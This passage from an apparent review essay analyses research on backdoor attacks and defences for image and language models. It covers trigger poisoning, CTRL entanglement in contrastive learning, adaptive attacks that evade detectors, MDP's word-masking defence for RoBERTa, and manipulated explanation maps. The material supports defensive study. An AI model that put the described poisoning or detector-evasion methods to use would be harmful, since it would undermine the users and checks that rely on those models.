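Partial fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors, as expected, because it leaves the tampered extractor unchanged. Full fine-tuning nearly eliminated Reflection Backdoor and greatly weakened BadNet, the simplest attack, which retrains a model on images with a fixed trigger. It had little effect on Latent Backdoor, which was designed for this situation and targets the extractor's features instead of the model's final output. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on the attack, and a clinic can't count on its own training to remove one.

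However, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned these models on the original training data, and a clinic's data would be different. When they moved trojaned models from ImageNet to CIFAR10, BadNet still succeeded 77% of the time. IMC fell to 14.3%, and Latent Backdoor, which had survived fine-tuning best, did worst at 10%, which is chance. Pang and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks transfer better, and suggest that strong attacks fit their triggers too closely to the original data. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because BadNet is the only clear success. Reflection Backdoor, one of the weaker attacks on CIFAR10, succeeded only 11% of the time, and most attacks failed in the opposite direction, from CIFAR10 to ImageNet.

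### What the defences achieved

The next table covers five defences that try to disable a backdoor without first finding it. Randomised smoothing and down-upsampling blur or perturb each incoming image, and manifold projection rebuilds it to resemble normal ones. Fine-pruning removes rarely used parts of the model and retrains the rest. Adversarial retraining applies adversarial training to the downloaded model. Before any defence, BadNet succeeded 93.3% of the time and the other two attacks 100%. The figures are changes in percentage points.

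| Defence | BadNet success | Latent Backdoor success | IMC success | Clean accuracy of an untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Down-upsampling | −2.2 | −4.1 | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| Manifold projection | −6.0 | −42.6 | −16.0 | −11.2 |
| Fine-pruning | −82.9 | −27.6 | −26.9 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial retraining | −83.2 | −90.1 | −89.7 | −11.1 |

Only adversarial retraining worked against all three attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Few clinics would accept that many extra mistakes on ordinary patients to guard against an attack that may never happen. Fine-pruning barely lowers clean accuracy and would be a sensible precaution against crude attacks. Pang and colleagues describe manifold projection as generally effective too, but their results contradict this, since it hardly affected BadNet and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

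Filters that look for triggers in incoming images were just as uneven. With false alarms held at 5%, a filter called STRIP caught 99% of IMC's triggers and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but only 7% of BadNet's. Its average over all eight attacks is 36%, but, in line with Carlini's point about averages, an attacker who knew that the clinic used STRIP would choose BadNet and get past it 93% of the time.

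Pang and colleagues also tested five tools that inspect the model itself. Each gives the model a score, and a score above 2 marks it as suspicious. ABS gave scores above 2 for all seven attacks for which they report its results. Two other tools, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, gave no score above 1.3 for any attack.

None of these attacks was designed to beat the defence it faced. To test adaptive attacks, the researchers chose one defence from each of four families (manifold projection, adversarial retraining, STRIP and ABS) and redesigned IMC to evade each one. The new versions did much better against all four. With a larger trigger, success against manifold projection rose by 80 points, and STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that most existing defences are "potentially evadable". That wording is a little broad, since they tested four of the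 14 defences, but those four included the best performers in the earlier tests.

### Whether TrojanZoo avoids DEEPSEC's faults

Pang and colleagues mostly compare attacks and defences fairly. They measured each attack against the defended system and reported every pairing separately, so readers can find a defence's worst case. They averaged results over ten trojaned models for each setting and gave standard deviations for the main defence results. They also ran adaptive attacks, which Ling and colleagues had left out, and recommended that researchers test every new defence against one.

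Some of Carlini's objections still apply. The large tables contain only non-adaptive results, and a hurried reader could take them as a ranking of defences. Randomised smoothing and adversarial retraining were designed to resist small adversarial changes, so we can learn little about how well smoothing does that from its failure against triggers. Pang and colleagues also re-implemented all the methods. When two inspection tools never detect anything, the tools may be poor or the new versions may contain errors, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

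The comparison also involves a conflict of interest, because the same group developed IMC, the strongest attack in many of the tests and the basis of all the adaptive ones. IMC's success is plausible, since it optimises more things at once than its rivals, but a comparison by people with no attack of their own would be more convincing.

TrojAI, a contest set up by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, comes closer to that. Pang and colleagues say it has more than 10,000 trojaned models for images and language, far more than their own pool. Contestants must say which models are trojaned without knowing what attack produced them. This secrecy is useful because contestants can't tune a defence to an attack they don't know, but Pang and colleagues count it as a drawback because it makes it hard to learn which attacks a defence handles badly. A more serious limit is that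 the attacks are fixed in advance, so nobody can adapt one to a promising defence. The contest also covers only defences that inspect finished models.

BackdoorBench, which Baoyuan Wu and colleagues released in 2022, is closer to TrojanZoo in purpose. It began with eight attacks and nine defences and tested each pairing with different shares of poisoned training data, a method of attack that TrojanZoo's experiments mostly leave out. The expanded version they published in 2025 covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, which makes it a better starting point than DEEPSEC or the 2022 version of TrojanZoo for anyone who wants to compare recent methods. Even with a larger library, someone still has to design adaptive attacks by studying each new defence and working out how to get around it.

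## Why backdoors are hard to detect and remove

Many backdoor defences assume that an input with a trigger leaves a distinct trace inside the model. This assumption comes from supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. If an attacker has poisoned the clinic's training photographs with a small mark and the label "benign", the model can fit them by learning only the link between the mark and the label, without using the lesions. It should therefore learn the poisoned photographs sooner than the clean ones, give them features that form a separate cluster, and use some units of the network specifically to detect the mark. Changing the rest of a marked photograph should also barely affect the model's prediction. Researchers have built defences on each of these four expectations.

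Wang's group tested the premise on contrastive learning, which uses no labels, and found that it mostly fails there.

### A backdoor without labels

Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images. The training software makes altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The extractor learns to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. SimCLR, a common version, minimises

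−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)/τ) / ( exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻)/τ) ) ],

where *x* and *x*⁺ are copies of one image, each *x*⁻ is a copy of some other image, the dot measures similarity and τ is a constant.

Unlabelled images are plentiful on the web, where an attacker can add some too, but an attacker cannot attach a false label when there are no labels. Early attacks did poorly as a result. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, describe a much stronger one called CTRL. (The lead author is Wang's former student Changjiang Li, who also led the defence study discussed below.)

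In CTRL, the attacker adds a faint trigger, *r*, to some images of the class they want the system to choose. In a simplified model, the features of a poisoned image are a mixture, (1−α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*), where α is the trigger's weight. Training makes two altered copies of that image more similar. Multiplying out their similarity gives

(1−α)² *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) + α² *f*(*r*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + α(1−α) [*f*(*x*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + *f*(*r*)·*f*(*x*⁺)].

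When the trigger's features resemble those of the chosen class, ordinary training creates the link the attacker wants. Li and colleagues call this "entanglement". The attack works only if the trigger survives cropping and recolouring, so the CTRL attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, much as FTrojan does, instead of using a patch.

With 1% of the training images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 62–85% of the time on CIFAR10, depending on the version of contrastive learning. It succeeded 42–84% of the time on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 20–39% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An earlier attack that used a patch succeeded 33–53% of the time on CIFAR10 and about 10% or less on the other two datasets.

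The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 99%, but that figure is for CIFAR10 with a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the training images. When the trigger was equally strong in both, the success rate was 36%. The claim that contrastive and supervised learning are "comparably vulnerable" is also too broad. In the group's later comparison on the ImageNet subset, supervised backdoors succeeded 84–98% of the time and contrastive ones 42–48%.

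The evidence for entanglement itself is better. If entanglement is the explanation, a trigger that is too strong should fail, because it overwhelms the image and leaves little of the chosen class to link to. When the researchers raised the trigger's strength in both training and use, the attack's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero, whereas a supervised backdoor's reaches about 100% and stays there. The fall would not be expected if the model had simply memorised the trigger.

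Earlier work had found that training without labels can make models more resistant to adversarial inputs, presumably because altered copies of an image keep similar features. Li and colleagues also suggest a trade-off, since the same property lets CTRL work. They present this as speculation and did not compare models that had more or less of the property.

### Which defences fail

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) planted similar backdoors using both kinds of training. They used the same network design, poisoned 1% of the data and adjusted the length of training so that accuracy on clean data was similar.

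In supervised learning, the model's error on poisoned images often fell almost to zero within the first few rounds of training, whereas in contrastive learning it fell about as fast as the error on clean images. The researchers also looked for the images whose features were most similar to those of clean images in the attacker's chosen class. In one contrastive model, about 31% of these neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the class itself. In supervised models, the features of poisoned images were far from those of the class whose label they carried.

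Without labels, only the content of the poisoned images ties them to the chosen class, so the extractor has to learn the content and the trigger together. It learns both throughout the network. When the researchers cut the extractor off at successively later layers, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and attack success from 15.2% to 86.4%. A defender therefore can't remove the backdoor by discarding a late layer and keeping the useful ones.

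The next table gives results on CIFAR10 for three defences, with a trigger spread over the whole image.

| Defence | What it relies on | Supervised backdoor | Contrastive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The model learns poisoned images sooner | Found 92.8% of poisoned images | Found 2.4% |
| SCAn | Poisoned images have separate features | Found 63.0% | Found 28.0% |
| Fine-pruning | The trigger uses units that clean images leave idle | Removing about 240 units stopped the attack | Stopped the attack only when nearly all units were gone |

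Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside the most suspicious 1% of images in this test, so picking at random would have found 1% of the poisoned ones. STRIP, which perturbs an incoming image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, caught 1.1% of triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate, no better than chance.

The trigger explains some of these failures. NeuralCleanse works out the smallest trigger that would push images into each class, and it too raises an alarm at scores above 2. It missed both contrastive backdoors, scoring 0.72 for the spread-out trigger and 1.09 for a patch. In supervised learning it detected the patch, with a score of 4.57, but missed the spread-out trigger, with a score of 1.47, although the paper counts that as a success. SCAn also did much better against contrastive patches when allowed 2% false alarms, finding 76.7% of poisoned images, compared with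 85.5% in supervised learning. Entanglement makes detection harder, but a faint trigger over the whole image is hard to find in either setting.

### What still works

In contrastive learning, the features of poisoned images sit much closer together than those of any clean class, even though they lie among the clean images of the attacker's target class. Li and colleagues used this to filter the training data, then retrained the model. At one setting, the filter removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 13.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance, and clean accuracy fell by only 2 points.

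The filter has to catch nearly every poisoned image. When the researchers poisoned 5% of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, a stricter setting removed 97.8% of the poisoned images and hardly any clean ones, but the about 55 poisoned images left were enough for the attack to succeed 59.8% of the time. When they poisoned 1%, a slower filtering method found 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours instead of about 10 seconds.

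The clinic can't filter data it never sees, but it can prune the model. One method uses only the model's parameters to estimate how strongly each filter could react to a small change in its input, then removes the most sensitive filters. This cut attack success to 14.3%, with clean accuracy at 80.4%. However, the range of settings that worked was about a sixth as wide as for supervised backdoors. The researchers call the method "data-free", but in practice it needed some labelled data, because they chose the setting by watching where clean accuracy began to drop. Combining pruning with a badly tuned data filter reduced attack success from 43.8% to 12.6%.

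Adding strong random noise to the training images, a simpler remedy in the CTRL paper, worked about as well. It cut the attack's success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Li and colleagues argue that a defender can't know how much noise to add without knowing the trigger, and weaker noise left the attack intact. None of these tests included an adaptive attack, such as one that spreads the poisoned images' features further apart.

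Researchers have since tested other defences against CTRL, including the one in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025). A review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, still describes contrastive learning as susceptible to backdoor attacks, including in models that combine images and text.

### Finding a trigger by hiding words

Defenders have an advantage with text that they lack with images, because text comes in separate words that they can hide one at a time. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses this in a defence called MDP.

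This defence is meant for users with very little data, 16 labelled examples per class in the main tests. They use the language model without retraining it. To judge a film review, for example, they add a phrase with a gap, such as "the movie is ___", and see whether the model fills it with a word like "great" or "terrible". Many earlier defences need far more examples to learn what normal text looks like.

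For each labelled example, MDP records the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary when filling the gap, and uses these records as reference points. It measures how far the model's output for a new text is from each reference point, then hides words at random and measures again. Hiding one word of a clean text usually changes the output little, but hiding a trigger shifts it sharply because the trigger caused the model's prediction. MDP flags a text if its distances from the reference points vary too much as different words are hidden.

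MDP depends heavily on its reference points. When it tracked only the model's confidence in its answer, it missed between 10% and 83% of triggered texts.

The method creates a dilemma for the attacker. Take a text of *n* words, one of which is the trigger. Let κ⁺ be the probability of the attacker's class when an ordinary word is hidden, and κ⁻ the probability when the trigger is hidden. The function *h* turns each probability into a distance from a reference point, and γ is the level of variation at which MDP raises an alarm. To escape detection, the attacker needs

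|*h*(κ⁺) − *h*(κ⁻)| ≤ γ *n* / √(*n*−1).

This rearranges the formula for the standard deviation of *n* measurements when one differs from the rest. A strong backdoor needs a high κ⁺, which widens the gap on the left. A backdoor weak enough to stay under the limit may not change the verdict.

But the right-hand side grows roughly with the square root of the text's length, so the attacker is less constrained in longer texts. At the same alarm level, a 400-word review would allow a gap four times as large as a 24-word sentence, and the test sentences averaged between 10 and 24 words. The proof also assumes a single trigger word, so it doesn't cover a trigger that keeps working whichever of its words is hidden.

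The researchers tested five attacks on RoBERTa-large, using five collections of sentences. MDP missed between 0% and 10.9% of triggered texts and wrongly rejected at most 5.4% of clean ones. STRIP missed at least 60% of triggered texts in every test. The researchers say MDP missed the fewest in all 25 tests, but their own results show that a rival, ONION, missed fewer in three. ONION looks for words that make a text read unnaturally, so it struggled when the trigger was a natural sentence or sat inside one.

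MDP did especially well against an attack that requires several words to appear together, missing at most 5%. That fits the theory, because hiding any one of the words breaks the combination. Zhang and colleagues used word combinations to guard against searches for single trigger words, but this may make their attack easier for a defence like MDP to detect.

MDP's performance also depends on how the user writes the added phrase. It worked best when the phrase was a set of numerical values tuned by software, and it missed up to 38% of triggered texts when the phrase was in ordinary words. All the tests involved sorting sentences into classes, and a model that writes long answers has no single gap to compare.

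The group's later defences for language models include PromptFix (2024), which removes backdoors using a few examples, according to the ALPS Lab's publication list. RobustKV (2025) addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards and, unlike backdoors, work on models that nobody has tampered with. RobustKV deletes entries from the cache where the model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read.

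### Two related kinds of protection

AdvMind (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) creates a similar dilemma for attackers who make adversarial inputs by repeatedly querying an online model. Each round of queries moves towards the class the attacker wants, so the service can infer that class from the direction of the queries. AdvMind identified it correctly more than 75% of the time after fewer than three batches of queries. Attackers can hide their aim with fake queries, but doing so raised the number of queries they needed by more than 60%.

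Some artists add faint noise to their pictures so that diffusion models, which generate images, cannot learn their style. This noise leaves a detectable trace. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a protected picture changes visibly when a diffusion model encodes and rebuilds it, while an unprotected one stays almost the same. Software can use that difference to remove much of the protection, and a simple redesign of the noise did not solve the problem, so the noise is not reliable protection on its own.

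### Whether explanations can serve as a check

If a clinic can't inspect a model's parameters, it might check an explanation of each result. A common kind is an attribution map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced the result. A doctor might become suspicious if the map highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the lesion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* that an attacker can manipulate both a model's classification and the map used to explain it. They tested four types of map on two image models. The altered images produced the attacker's chosen class at least 96% of the time, and their maps closely resembled those of the original images. The same was true of a system that sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Ordinary adversarial inputs, made without regard to the maps, could be detected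 from their maps.

They argue that this happens because each type of map describes only part of what the model does, so an attacker can change the model's prediction without changing the map. They could even make the maps highlight random patches while keeping the false prediction. An image made to fool one type of map rarely fooled another, so using several types would help, at least until attackers target them all at once. The attackers in these tests had full access to both the model and the software that draws the maps.

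The TrojanZoo study, by contrast, reported that interpretability strengthens defences against backdoors. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can add evidence that an attacker must falsify and still be unsafe as the only check. Not every defence that uses explanations benefits from them. NeuronInspect, which looks for backdoors in explanations of a model's output, detected none in the TrojanZoo comparison.

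A fixed map also gives the user no way to follow up a suspicion. *i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) lets people examine a model through short commands based on database queries. A user can ask which features matter within one part of an image, how their importance changes from layer to layer, or which features explain why the model classified two images differently. The researchers ran three studies with 50 online workers each.

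In the first task, two models disagreed about an image and the workers had to decide which was right. With i-Algebra, their accuracy rose by about 30%. The paper's introduction says they also worked 29% faster, but its results section reports no significant change in speed.

The second study used the deceptive images from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Workers who could examine several layers and regions identified these images about 26% more accurately than those who saw only a basic map, but took about five minutes per image instead of one. That much time would be reasonable for a disputed cancer diagnosis but not for every photograph a clinic receives.

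The third study, on poisoned training data, had weak results. An automatic filter had found only 48 of 447 poisoned images in one class and wrongly flagged 654 clean ones. Workers then judged images the filter had misclassified and were right 58.6% of the time. The reported figures imply that about 54% of those images were poisoned, so a worker who called every image poisoned would have done almost as well. The study had no comparison group using ordinary maps.

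### A test on 30,000 models

Most of the experiments above used a handful of models that the researchers had trained themselves. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, used more than 30,000 models to examine detectors that need neither clean examples nor assumptions about the attack. Such detectors would suit a clinic that has just downloaded an extractor. Wang co-wrote an earlier one, FreeEagle, in 2023.

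In the CISPA test, existing detectors of this kind failed on most pre-trained models, although their makers had reported strong results. The researchers say this creates "a false sense of security". They improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a new one that also uses convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation process settles. It outperformed the existing methods, but the researchers list ways attacks could still evade detection.

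The result applies to detection in general, not only to FreeEagle. It also fits the contrastive-learning study, in which defences that worked on one kind of training failed on another. It means that the first check in Wang's plan for "lifelong security", on the newly acquired model, is less reliable, so a clean result from such a detector is a poor reason to skip the later checks.
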